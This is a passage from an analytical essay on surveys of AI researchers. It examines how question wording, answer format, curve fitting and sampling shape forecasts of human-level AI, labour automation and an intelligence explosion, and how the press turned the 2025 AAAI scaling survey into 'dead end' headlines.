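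The speed-up question is about what will happen, and the answers suggest a lower figure. Suppose a respondent gave both median answers, 20% within two years and 80% within thirty, and thought that after the second year, a speed-up that hadn't yet begun had the same chance of beginning each year. She would then put the chance of a speed-up within five years at about 31%. This is only a rough check, because a group's medians may not describe any one person, but it fits the idea that "could" and "if" raised the answers to the argument question.

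The 80% for thirty years covers gradual acceleration as well as an explosion. If the rate of technological improvement rose by 8% a year, it would be ten times higher after thirty years, with no sudden break. A respondent who expected this could answer 100% for thirty years and 0% for two. The two-year answer is much closer to what people usually mean by an explosion, though it excludes one that starts slowly and speeds up sharply in the third or fourth year.

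Grace and colleagues write in their summary that the median participant did not expect a rapid acceleration overall but gave the possibility substantial credence.

### Why someone might give a low answer

The median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people within two years of HLMI. Some of the doubt could come from belief in a technical limit. A respondent might think that intelligence can't rise far above the human level, or might agree with Thorstad that falling returns to research would hold back self-improvement. Comparing the two-year and thirty-year answers helps show how much of the doubt such a belief could explain. Someone who answered 10% for two years and 60% for thirty thinks there is a 50% chance that machines will become vastly better between those dates, so 50 points of her initial 90% doubt were only about speed. Belief in a permanent limit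 can account for at most the remaining 40%, which, like the 25% in Müller and Bostrom's poll, also includes the chance that machines become vastly better later.

The definition of HLMI gives another reason for a low answer over two years. It includes the instruction "think feasibility, not adoption", so the two years start when machines can do every task, even if hardly anyone is using them yet. But the speed-up question is about how fast technology actually improves worldwide. Companies would have to buy the machines, build laboratories and factories for them, and wait for experiments and clinical trials to finish. A respondent who expected all this to take ten years would give a low two-year answer without believing in any limit on intelligence.

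People might also choose not to use the machines. As in Müller and Bostrom's poll, only the timing question includes the assumption that science continues undisrupted, so respondents could reasonably give a low answer to the speed-up question because of a possible ban or war.

A respondent might give a low answer because she expects an explosion to come early. HLMI requires machines to beat people at every task, but AI could take over most research years before it could do the work of a surgeon or an electrician. If that made technological progress ten times faster before HLMI arrived, she might think a further tenfold increase in the two years afterwards unlikely. Her answer would look the same in the survey as that of someone who expects no explosion.

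More recent evidence makes this possibility harder to dismiss. On 5 November 2026 the research group METR reported that AI development at Anthropic was already roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and based this estimate on scores in well-specified tests. Outsiders can't check the most important evidence because Anthropic redacted it as proprietary, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Even if the figure is right, a doubling at one AI company is much smaller than a tenfold rise in global technological progress. But it would mean that AI had begun to speed up AI research well before HLMI. The researchers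 surveyed in December 2024 gave their answers nearly two years before METR's report.

Some low answers may be mistakes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI Impacts Survey* that machines able to do everything better than people would obviously make technological progress ten times faster, unless people had the wisdom and ability to mostly not use them. He says AI would become vastly better than humans zero years after HLMI. He concludes that many respondents weren't thinking clearly.

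He is right that the definition of HLMI is much more demanding than it sounds, and a respondent who pictured something like a clever human assistant would give too low an answer. But his "zero years" goes too far. Machines will probably pass people at different tasks at different times. When HLMI arrives, they may be vastly better at arithmetic and chess but only slightly better at the task they mastered last, and the question requires them to be vastly better at *all* professions. This could explain why the answers to the speed-up question are higher than those to the vastly-better question over both periods, since faster technological progress requires machines to excel at research, but they need not excel at nursing or teaching.

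There is direct evidence that some respondents misread other questions in the survey. In the 2023 wave, 196 people, about 7% of the total, gave a lower probability that something would have happened by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible. Grace and colleagues removed these answers. They also suspected that some people misunderstood a question about what drives AI progress, because surprisingly many entered exactly 0% or 100%. These errors are too few to account for the 47% who doubted the explosion argument, but subtler misreadings, such as treating HLMI as less capable than its definition requires, would not be detectable in the data.

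### Does the survey lean toward alarm?

When the 2023 results came out in January 2024, most of the headlines were about a 5% chance that AI would wipe out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* then reported the charge that the survey's funding and questions are biased toward alarm. The dispute is mostly about extinction, but it also affects the explosion questions, because the same organisation wrote them and the same people answered them.

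The charge is hardest to test where it concerns funding. Funding could influence which subjects AI Impacts asks about and which results it promotes. It could influence the analysis less, because Grace and colleagues registered their methods in advance and AI Impacts has since released a reanalysis with open-source code.

Respondents to the argument question read a case for an explosion and no case against it. Later in the survey, a different set of questions opens with a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that advanced AI might do exactly what people ask for and not what they want, again without a counterargument. A critic could reasonably expect a one-sided introduction to make respondents more likely to agree. Any such effect was too weak to produce agreement, since nearly half the respondents still called the explosion argument unlikely. AI Impacts could test for the effect by showing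 half its respondents a short version of Thorstad's objections and comparing the two groups.

AI Impacts defends the extinction results by pointing to their consistency. According to its *FAQ* on the survey's methods, everyone who completed the 2023 survey answered two questions about outcomes like extinction, and the survey used four wordings in all. The median answer was 5% for three of the wordings and 10% for the fourth, which is a good answer to the objection that the 5% came from one badly chosen phrase.

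The median answer was 10% when AI Impacts asked about extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. It was 5% when the question was about the same outcome caused by future AI advances of any kind. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to that outcome, so the narrower question should have had the lower answer. The mean was also higher for the narrower question, at 19.4% compared with 16.2%, and the 2022 wave had the same pattern. Different people answered the two wordings, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but naming a specific cause seems to have made the disaster easier to imagine.

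Consistency between similar questions also can't reveal a bias that affects all of them. Grace and colleagues cite a study by Karger and colleagues (2023) in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. The graduates' answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked, and were much lower when they first saw example odds of other unlikely events. Grace and colleagues suggest that AI researchers' quantitative training might make them less susceptible, and note that respondents who had thought more about the risks gave higher numbers. That is some reassurance, but people who already find a risk plausible are also more likely to think about it.

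Answers can look very different when the question is open. Portfolio cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. As Portfolio points out, this is compatible with AI Impacts' results, because a person can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about something else. But it shows that few researchers bring up extinction unprompted, and that the large numbers in ESPAI come from people whom AI Impacts asked about it directly.

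Low response rates are the other main worry. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers unconcerned about AI risk may not have opened the survey, and would have given different answers if they had. If people who think the explosion argument is likely to be right had responded at twice the rate of everyone else, their 29% share of the answers would correspond to about 17% of the researchers invited.

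Grace and colleagues looked for signs of this kind of bias and found none large enough to change the results much. In the peer-reviewed version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues add that most groups responded at similar rates. But researchers can only compare groups using what they know about the people who didn't reply, and they don't know what those people think about an intelligence explosion. The payment and the vague invitation are better safeguards, because they give people a reason to take part that is unrelated to their opinions.

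The respondents' other answers also suggest that the sample was not full of alarmed researchers. In 2023, 38% said that faster AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 35% preferred slower progress. More than half of those who answered a question about public concern attributed it largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Sarma and colleagues raise the possibility of a different bias, toward researchers optimistic about the field's potential. People who expect AI to stall soon have less reason to build a career in it, so a survey of those who publish at its main conferences could understate belief in technical limits even if everyone replied.

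In the 2024 wave, the response rate fell from 15% to 10%, and the median answer to the general extinction question doubled from 5% to 10%. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, which suggests that a modest shift moved the median from one popular round number to the next. Losing unworried respondents would also raise the median, but a large loss should have raised the share who wanted slower AI progress too. That share stayed at about 34%, although the share who wanted progress to be much slower rose from 5% to 9%.

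## The same milestone in different words

The most quoted result from ESPAI is the year by which respondents, taken together, give HLMI a 50% chance of existing. In the 2023 survey, that year was 2047. AI Impacts asked other respondents in the same survey about full automation of labor (FAOL), and their combined answer was 2116. Read literally, the definitions imply that FAOL should come no later than HLMI.

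### Every task and every occupation

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and full automation of labor (FAOL) requires the same for every occupation. Both questions exclude work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

A surgeon's job is made up of tasks, such as reading scans, deciding whether to operate, cutting and stitching. Running the whole department is a task too, only a larger one. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do the surgeon's job, and the same goes for every other occupation. FAOL must therefore have arrived by the time HLMI does. It could also arrive earlier, since some tasks belong to no occupation. So for any year $t$,

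$$P(\text{FAOL by } t) \ge P(\text{HLMI by } t)$$

and FAOL can't reach 50% later than HLMI. In every wave of ESPAI, the combined answers have broken this rule.

| Wave | HLMI 10% likely | FAOL 10% likely | HLMI 50% likely | FAOL 50% likely | Gap at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2036 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
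| 2024 | – | – | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The first three rows come from Grace and colleagues, who also give the 2016 FAOL date as 2136 in their text. The 2024 dates come from Portfolio.hu, which lists the 2022 HLMI date as 2059 instead of 2060.

Since 2022, the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts has shrunk in years but not in proportion. In 2016, the FAOL forecast was 2.7 times as far away as the HLMI forecast (122 years against 45). In 2023 and 2024, it was about four times as far away.

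Sarma and colleagues cite the 69-year gap as a framing effect, but they pair it with Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI, which only requires a machine to match a typical human in most professions. A long gap would be reasonable under that definition, because machines could match typical workers in most jobs decades before they beat everyone in all of them. The gap is puzzling only because ESPAI's definition of HLMI is much more demanding.

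### What could explain the gap

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. It is already present in the raw answers, so the statistical processing did not create it. Tom Adamczewski lists the raw answers from the 2023 wave in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024). Respondents who were asked when each milestone would be 50% likely gave median answers of 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for FAOL. Others gave probabilities for set periods, and their median answers were 50% for HLMI within 40 years and 10% for FAOL within 50 years.

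One possible cause is that only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents who fear a war or a ban could therefore give FAOL a lower probability without contradicting themselves. The average probability was 55% for HLMI within 40 years and 25% for FAOL within 50. For the missing assumption to explain the whole difference, respondents would have to see at least a 55% chance of a major disruption within 50 years, because a 45% chance of undisrupted science multiplied by the 55% for HLMI already gives about 25%. Some researchers may be that pessimistic, but it is hard to believe that the average one is.

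The definitions also differ in that HLMI refers to what machines "can" do and FAOL to machines that "could be built". This difference can't explain any of the gap, because it makes FAOL the easier milestone to reach.

The questions that come first may explain the difference better. Before they reach FAOL, respondents estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then name an occupation they expect to be among the last to be automated, and estimate when it could be. In 2023 the most common choices were jobs in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences and health care. So when respondents date FAOL, they have just thought hard about a job that machines will struggle with. The HLMI question doesn't prompt respondents to look for the hardest task, and they can easily date "every task" without thinking of a hard one.

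The changes between waves fit this explanation. Among people asked when the milestones would be 50% likely, the average answer for the last occupation (after trimming extreme replies) moved 32 years closer between 2022 and 2023. The FAOL answer moved 38 years closer, and the HLMI answer only 12. FAOL dates therefore seem to follow the occupation respondents have just named. But a general change of mind about difficult jobs would also move both answers, even if the order of the questions had no effect. AI Impacts could settle this by giving a random half of the FAOL group the final question without the ones before it.

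The remaining explanation is that people think of tasks and occupations differently. A researcher may picture a task as something short and well defined, like the tests usually used to score AI systems, and a job as years of responsibility for messy problems. The 2016 answers support this, because respondents expected the job of AI researcher to be automated much later than "every task", even though AI research is made up of tasks. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, respondents who had studied in North America gave HLMI a 50% chance within 74 years, but their median estimate for automating AI researchers was 124 years. For those who had studied in Asia, the figures were 30 and 109 years.

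But the difference between tasks and jobs can't fully explain the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates. In 2023 the combined forecast also put HLMI before the solution of a single long-standing problem in mathematics, which is clearly a task. Respondents seem to give later dates whenever a question names something specific and hard. If so, the HLMI date is probably too early to reflect what they believe about *every* task, and the FAOL date may be closer. But 2116 isn't necessarily the better forecast of what will happen, because thinking of a hard job can also make people too pessimistic.

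Grace and colleagues derive a third estimate from respondents' experience of their own fields. Respondents said how long they had worked in an area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. An area that had covered a quarter of the distance in five years would need another fifteen at the same pace. The median projection in 2023 was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far below the 93 for FAOL. This only weakly supports the HLMI date, though, because human-level performance in most areas of AI research is still a long way from beating people at everything.

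### Years for a probability, or a probability for a year

The second effect of wording comes from the format of the question. In 2016, AI Impacts randomly gave some respondents the fixed-probabilities format, with levels of 10%, 50% and 90%, and others the fixed-years format. (The 2016 paper lists the periods in the fixed-years format as 10, 25 and 50 years. Later accounts give 10, 20 and 40 for HLMI, and Grace and colleagues say that the 40 was originally a mistake for 50.)

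On every question about dates, the fixed-years group expected later arrival than the fixed-probabilities group. A regression in the 2016 paper, controlling for region, gender, seniority and citations, suggests that the fixed-probabilities format shortened the expected time to HLMI by about 29%, though the effect was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044). The researchers found no clear guidance on which format produces more accurate forecasts, so they averaged the two.

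The effect was larger in 2023. The combined forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI was 17 years away in the fixed-probabilities format and 34 years away in the fixed-years format. Adamczewski found the same pattern for retail sales jobs. In the fixed-years group, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could do the job by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities group, about 85% of people gave that year or an earlier one for the same 50% chance. AI Impacts assigned the formats at random, so differences between the groups' members can't plausibly explain this.

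In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues tested the formats on another sample. In late 2019 they wrote to all 2,652 authors at the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, and 524 replied. Of those, 289 gave usable forecasts for human-level machine intelligence, which the survey defined as machines collectively able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance of this by 2060.

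Zhang and colleagues then looked for respondent characteristics that predicted timelines. In a model with only demographic variables, people with a first degree from Asia gave timelines 49% shorter than people with one from North America. When the researchers added features of the survey, question format became the only significant predictor, with the fixed-probabilities group giving timelines 57% shorter than the other group. At that rate, someone who would have said 40 years in the other format would say about 17 in the fixed-probabilities format.

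In 2019, knowing which version of the form a researcher had filled in would have helped predict her date for human-level AI. Background may still have an influence, because a sample of 289 can easily miss a moderate effect, and in the 2016 regression, region mattered far more than format.

Zhang and colleagues' milestone, forecast for 2060, leaves out nearly a tenth of tasks and compares machines with the median worker, so it should arrive well before ESPAI's HLMI. Yet when they reanalysed the 2016 answers with their own method, HLMI came out at 2058. They had also asked the 2016 respondents about the original HLMI again. Among the 49 whose answers they could match, the forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people the change was not statistically significant. Respondents seem to be strongly affected by the format of a question, which should not matter, and only weakly by differences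 in definition that should matter a lot.

Neither paper explains why the two formats produce different answers. One possible reason is that respondents asked when HLMI will be 90% likely assume that it will reach that probability eventually. Respondents who believe in limits can express their doubt more easily in the fixed-years format, by giving a low percentage for the last date.

### From three answers to one date

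Nobody in ESPAI answers both formats, and respondents in the fixed-years format may never mention 50% at all. The published dates therefore depend on a calculation:

1. Each respondent supplies three points, each consisting of a number of years and a probability.
2. The analysts fit a smooth curve to the three points, which gives a probability for every year.
3. They average all the respondents' curves, year by year, and find the year in which the average reaches 50%.

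For the second step, AI Impacts and Zhang and colleagues used the gamma distribution, a standard curve for waiting times. The probability that the milestone has arrived within $t$ years is

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(k)} \int_0^{t/\theta} u^{k-1} e^{-u}\, du$$

where $\Gamma(k)$ is a constant that makes the total come to 100%. The scale $\theta$ stretches or compresses the curve in time, and the shape $k$ determines whether the probability builds up quickly at first or after a delay. The computer picks the $k$ and $\theta$ that make the squared differences between the curve and the three answers as small as possible. With two adjustable numbers, the curve can pass through any two of the points but usually misses the third.

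Suppose a respondent gives a 20% chance within 10 years, 35% within 20 and 40% within 50. She adds 15 points in the second decade and only 5 in the following three, so she seems to think that current progress will either get there fairly soon or run out. The best-fitting gamma curve has a shape of about 0.37 and a scale of about 720 years. It compares with her answers as follows:

| Within | Her answer | Gamma curve | Curve that levels off |
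|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 20% | 23% | 20% |
| 20 years | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| 50 years | 40% | 42% | 40% |
| 100 years | – | 53% | 40% |
| 200 years | – | 65% | 40% |
| 1,000 years | – | 94% | 40% |

The gamma curve is within about five percentage points of her answers at the three dates she was asked about. Beyond those dates, it implies that she gives the milestone a 50% chance of happening within about 86 years and near-certainty eventually, though she said neither. A gamma curve always approaches certainty because it spreads 100% of the probability over future years and leaves none for "never". Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may believe human-level AI will never arrive, and suggest that assuming it will arrive partly explains why their combined curve is so steep.

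The last column comes from a curve with a ceiling:

$$p(t) = 0.4\left(1 - 2^{-(t/10)^{1.585}}\right)$$

After 10 years the power of 2 is one half, so the curve is halfway to its ceiling of 40%. After 20 years it is seven-eighths of the way there, and by 50 years it is within 0.01 percentage points of the ceiling. The other 60% is the probability that the milestone never arrives. On this reading, there is no year by which she considers it 50% likely.

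Her three answers can't show which curve is right. She might believe in a permanent obstacle, or expect a long stall and then slow progress over several centuries. A fourth question, about the chance that the milestone is ever reached, would distinguish these two views. Without it, the analysts have to assume one, and using the gamma curve means assuming that she doesn't believe in a permanent obstacle.

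The effect on the published dates depends on how far ahead they are. At 24 years, the distance from 2023 to the HLMI date, the gamma curve puts her probability at 32% and the curve with a ceiling puts it at 38%, so the fitting makes her look slightly more doubtful than she is. At 93 years, the distance to the FAOL date, the gamma curve puts it at 51% instead of 40%. The HLMI date lies within the period that respondents considered, and a few people like her would hardly move it. The FAOL date is more than forty years past the last year in the fixed-years format, so for half the sample the probability at that date is extrapolated from the curve. The distortion is greatest at the far end of the forecast. If a fifth of respondents held her view and everyone else was sure the milestone would come eventually, the average probability across all respondents could never exceed 88%, but the average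 of the fitted curves would keep rising toward 100%.

### Where the word "never" went

In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents type a number of years into a box, and some typed "never" or "infinity" instead. Grace and colleagues replaced these answers with 100 million years for 2023, and with the largest number anyone else had given for 2022. They found that the size of the substitute did not affect their results.

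The substitution makes it possible to estimate how many people wrote "never". In Adamczewski's figures, the mean answer for when HLMI would be 90% likely was 457,000 years, although the median was 50. About 875 people answered in this format, so each "never" adds about 114,000 years to the mean, and four of them account for almost all of it. At the 50% level, the mean was only 1,310 years, so nobody can have written "never" there. For FAOL, the same reasoning implies that no more than about 1% wrote "never", even at the 90% level.

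In Müller and Bostrom's poll, 16.5% of respondents ticked "never" at the 90% level and 4.1% at the 50% level. In ESPAI, only four of 875 people wrote "never", less than half a percent, even though HLMI is the harder milestone and should have made that answer more common. Opinion changed in the decade between the surveys, and the samples were different. But the answer formats also differed. Müller and Bostrom provided a box to tick, while ESPAI respondents had to write a word where the form asked for a number. Some doubters probably wrote 500 or 1,000 years instead. Others may have left the field blank and been dropped, because Grace and colleagues excluded incomplete answers. The few "nevers" in ESPAI therefore aren't good evidence that researchers have stopped believing in limits.

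### How far the analysis moves the dates

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers to see how much the published dates depend on the analysts' choices. He merged the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points, and took the median across respondents in each year instead of the mean.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% likely | 50% likely | 80% likely |
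|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2116 | 2843 |
| Both merged, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His own table has 2110 for the middle FAOL date, but his text agrees with Grace and colleagues on 2116.)

The choice of curve mattered least. Most fits were acceptable, and the combined forecast barely moved when Adamczewski changed the curve or the measure of error. Some of the gamma fits were very bad, though. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Adamczewski traces such errors to the use of squared differences, which count a five-percentage-point gap the same near certainty as near 50%, even though the gap near certainty is a much larger change in the odds. Changing the curve doesn't account for respondents who believe in a limit, because even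 his flexible curves are probability distributions over years and so add up to 100%.

Replacing the mean with the median had a much larger effect. The FAOL answers are sharply split, and for 2080 and 2100 Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents near zero and another near certainty. The lower a doubter's answer, the more it pulls down the mean, whereas the median depends only on how many answers fall on each side of it. This is why the original FAOL forecast, which used the mean, doesn't reach 80% until 2843. Adamczewski's 80% date of 2103 is earlier than both of the original dates, which merging the two forecasts could not have achieved without the change to the median.

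Adamczewski says he has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement. He chose it mainly because it gives the same result whether he combines probabilities or years. The choice matters for questions about limits because a median can stay the same while a large minority goes from thinking a milestone is far off to thinking it is impossible.

He argues for merging HLMI and FAOL because most readers will remember only one number, and at present they nearly always remember the earlier one. He checked 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey. Seven reported at least one of the two dates, of which six gave only HLMI and one gave both. He also points out that Grace and colleagues already merge answers from the two question formats, which also differ, so they can't object to merging in principle.

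The merged date of 2073 is hard to interpret. It is 26 years later than the answer for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 43 years earlier than the answer for full automation of labor (FAOL). If the HLMI respondents overlooked the word "every", half the answers are to an easier question than the one on the form, and averaging won't correct that. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes the changes in the reanalysis as improvements, but press coverage of the 2024 wave still gave separate dates for HLMI and FAOL.

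Adamczewski's simplest and most useful change is to show how widely the answers vary. Earlier charts had a narrow band around the combined forecast, which showed how precisely the survey had measured the average, but a casual reader could easily mistake it for the range of opinion. In his version, the middle half of respondents gave anything from a 1% to a 60% chance that machines could do all tasks or occupations by 2048, and from 25% to 100% by 2103. Part of that spread is disagreement between researchers, and part comes from differences in how the questions were worded. A quarter of respondents put the chance at 25% or less even by 2103, and the survey doesn't show how many of them expect the machines to arrive later and how many think they never will.

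## Whether current methods are enough: the AAAI survey and its headlines

The earlier surveys let respondents date a milestone without saying how it would be reached. In 2025 AAAI, the association whose fellows Etzioni had polled nine years earlier, published a survey that asked about a specific method. About 76% of those who answered thought that "scaling up" current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and several news sites announced that the industry had reached a dead end. The result is good evidence that many researchers doubted this route to AGI, but it provides very little evidence about whether they thought AGI was out of reach.

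### Who answered the AAAI survey

The survey was part of a larger study that Francesca Rossi, AAAI's outgoing president, presented at its 2025 conference, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). Rossi, who works at IBM, chaired a panel of 24 experienced researchers, including Etzioni and Russell, who had argued over the 2016 poll. Between summer 2024 and spring 2025, the panel wrote chapters on 17 topics, and AAAI surveyed its wider community on the same topics.

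AAAI (2025) counts 475 respondents, about a fifth of them students. Most (67%) were mainly affiliated with academia, and 19% worked in corporate research. Just over half were in North America, with about a fifth each in Asia and Europe.

Press reports usually describe the result as 76% of 475 researchers, but probably far fewer answered the AGI question, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose embodied AI, which covers robots and other agents that act in the physical world. For some other topics, the percentages are precise enough to work out how many people answered. The percentages in the chapter on AI agents mostly fit 167 respondents, and those on ethics and safety fit 160. If between 31% and 55% of the sample answered the AGI questions, the 76% represents about 110 to 200 people, rather than the 361 implied by the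 press reports.

With a random sample of 150, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points, so doubters would still be a clear majority. Self-selection is a bigger worry, because respondents chose to take the survey and then chose the topic. The embodied AI chapter includes a warning about this bias in its own results. A block of questions on AGI might attract enthusiasts or people tired of hearing about AGI, and the two groups would push the result in opposite directions.

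The respondents' other answers suggest that many of them doubted scaling because they favoured a particular alternative, symbolic methods, which apply explicit rules to explicit facts instead of learning patterns from data. Among those who took the reasoning questions, 61.8% estimated that at least half of the methods needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* reports that 84% thought neural networks alone would not be enough for AGI. Researchers who have spent their careers on symbolic methods have an obvious reason to think those methods necessary, but they may also be better at noticing what neural networks do badly.

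Their goals could also have influenced their forecasts. Teun van der Weij, who summarised the survey on the forum LessWrong, notes that 77% of respondents prioritised designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. People who dislike a project may be more likely to predict that it will fail, though nothing in the figures shows that this happened here.

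### What "scaling up current approaches" could mean

In its narrowest and most familiar sense, scaling means larger networks, more data and more compute. TechSpot describes the survey result in those terms, and Brodsky's IBM article *Beyond big models* sums up the idea under test as "the bigger the model, the smarter the AI". Russell seems to have meant this too. TechFinitive's *Today’s large language models may never be good enough* quotes him as telling New Scientist that the benefits of scaling "in the conventional sense" had plateaued about a year earlier.

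His qualification allows for less conventional kinds of scaling. Developers can have a trained model use more compute on each question, as they do with reasoning models, or train it further by rewarding success at tasks (reinforcement learning). A respondent could reasonably classify each as scaling or as a new method that uses a lot of compute.

"Current approaches" is just as vague. It could mean large language models, neural networks in general, or everything AI researchers were working on in early 2025. The widest reading includes symbolic solvers and hybrids that combine them with neural networks. AAAI describes such hybrids as an active area of research, so a respondent who expected AGI to come from a hybrid might have counted it as one of the current approaches or as a departure from them.

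A researcher might give a 10% chance that larger language models alone will be enough for AGI, 45% if developers can also use reinforcement learning, external tools and other known additions, and 70% if they can use any existing technique, including symbolic ones. With these same estimates, she could answer "very unlikely", "unlikely" or "likely", depending on how she reads the question.

As in Etzioni's poll, the answer options also don't show how strong each person's doubt was. Live Science and TechSpot both combine "unlikely" and "very unlikely" into a single figure, although "unlikely" could easily mean a 35% chance and "very unlikely" a 2% chance. A government that heard there was a 35% chance of getting AGI just by building bigger data centres would have good reason to prepare for it.

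### How the result became a "dead end"

The text of Landymore's Futurism article, *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*, stays close to the survey question, but the full headline ends with "Into a Dead End", which is a much stronger claim than the one respondents assessed. Respondents who answered "unlikely" could be right without scaling being a dead end, because scaling might fall short of AGI and still produce very useful systems, or produce an essential part of AGI that needs something else added to it.

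Live Science changed the subject from current approaches to large language models, and wrote that most respondents believed tech companies had reached a dead end that money could not get them out of. The first change weakens the claim, since doubting that language models alone will reach AGI is a more modest position than doubting all current approaches, but "dead end" strengthens it. The article doesn't support its headline. It describes reasoning models as a sign of continuing progress, and quotes Thomas Dietterich, a member of the AAAI panel, as saying that some of today's generative AI start-ups will probably be "wildly successful". It does cite the absence of GPT-5 as a sign of stagnation, but OpenAI released GPT-5 that August.

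The news agency AFP made the same substitution within one story. The version in Fortune (2025) describes the survey result as being about "scaling up current approaches" and places it beside a remark by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, about just scaling up language models. In the Digital Journal version, by Tom Barfield, a photo caption merges the two by saying that the survey's respondents doubt "'scaling up' LLMs".

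Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* attributes the finding to a panel of hundreds of researchers, but the panel had 24 members and the hundreds were survey respondents. TechSpot's more careful headline kept the word "alone", which leaves open the possibility that scaling is necessary but insufficient. RTInsights read the same survey as a sign of "cautious optimism".

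The panel's chapters don't support the idea of a blocking limit either. According to The Decoder, the panel saw that existing systems plan poorly over long periods, cannot keep learning after training, lack a humanlike memory for past events, and have trouble with cause and effect. Nobody had yet built the missing capabilities, but the list includes no argument that they can't be built. The embodied AI chapter goes further, saying that there seem so far to be "no intrinsic obstacles" to agents with human-level performance or beyond, and that researchers may already have some, or even most, of the building blocks. This was the opinion of the chapter's contributors, and AAAI's community might have disagreed, but it appeared in the same report that led to the headlines.

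### The Cybernews poll

Cybernews also asked about methods in its poll, in which 3.9% said that AGI cannot be achieved. The news site questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Playtech, all had written or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, including preprints that had not been peer-reviewed. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for.

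| Are current methods enough for AGI? | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| A fundamental breakthrough is needed | 52.4% | 54 |
| Current methods might be enough | 26.2% | 27 |
| Current methods are enough | 19.4% | 20 |

| When will AGI exist? | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| It already exists | 22.3% | 23 |
| Within two years | 24.3% | 25 |
| In three to five years | 19.4% | 20 |
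| It cannot be achieved | 3.9% | 4 |

The remaining 31 people must have given later dates or no date at all.

Four people called AGI unachievable. So at least 50 of the 54 who thought it needed a breakthrough beyond current methods, more than nine in ten, did not call it unachievable.

The two sets of answers also show that some respondents expected the breakthrough soon. In total, 68 people thought that AGI already existed or would exist within five years, but only 49 did *not* say that a breakthrough was needed, so at least 19 of the 68 must have said that one was. Assuming nobody thought that AGI already existed and still needed a breakthrough, those 19 expected both the breakthrough and AGI within five years. They make up at least a third of the people who said a breakthrough was needed.

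Respondents were not entirely consistent. More people said that AGI exists (23) than said that current methods are enough to build it (20), so at least three thought AGI had arrived without being sure that existing methods could produce it.

Few respondents ruled out the more dramatic possibilities. Asked about AI that improves itself with little human help, 26.2% said it already exists and only 2.9% said it will never happen. The poll defined superintelligence as AI considerably better than the best human experts across a wide range of fields. Of those who answered, 5.9% thought it already existed, 20.6% expected it in six to ten years, and 12.7% thought it might take more than 25 years.

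All these figures are unreliable. Even if the 103 people were a random sample, the true share who wanted a breakthrough could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 62%, and the share who thought AGI impossible from 1% to 10%. Nothing suggests that the sample was random. Playtech doesn't say how Cybernews found the respondents, how many it invited, or whether it told them the subject in advance. A student with one preprint would have qualified. A news site also has a commercial interest in striking results. Playtech cautions that the poll doesn't represent a consensus of the field.

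The poll took place while warnings from current and former employees of AI companies were in the news, which could have made worried researchers more likely to take part. Most of the coverage focused on researchers' worries. Playtech reported in its headline that almost 40% of researchers wanted slower development. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to cover the same poll, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop development. Both are right, because 39.2% chose slowing down and another 15.7% chose a temporary halt.

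The drop from 76% in AAAI's survey to 52% in Cybernews's a year and a half later can't show that doubts about current methods fell, because the polls reached different people and asked different questions. North Americans made up 53% of AAAI's respondents and 21% of Cybernews's. Someone who expects AGI to need several modest improvements, but no single great discovery, would tell AAAI that scaling alone is unlikely to succeed and tell Cybernews that current methods might be enough. If the 27 Cybernews respondents who said "might" are grouped with the 54 who said a breakthrough was needed, 79% would not say that current methods are enough, about the same as AAAI's 76%. If they are grouped instead with the 20 who were sure, 46% thought that current methods were, or might be, enough.

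### Is a missing breakthrough a limit?

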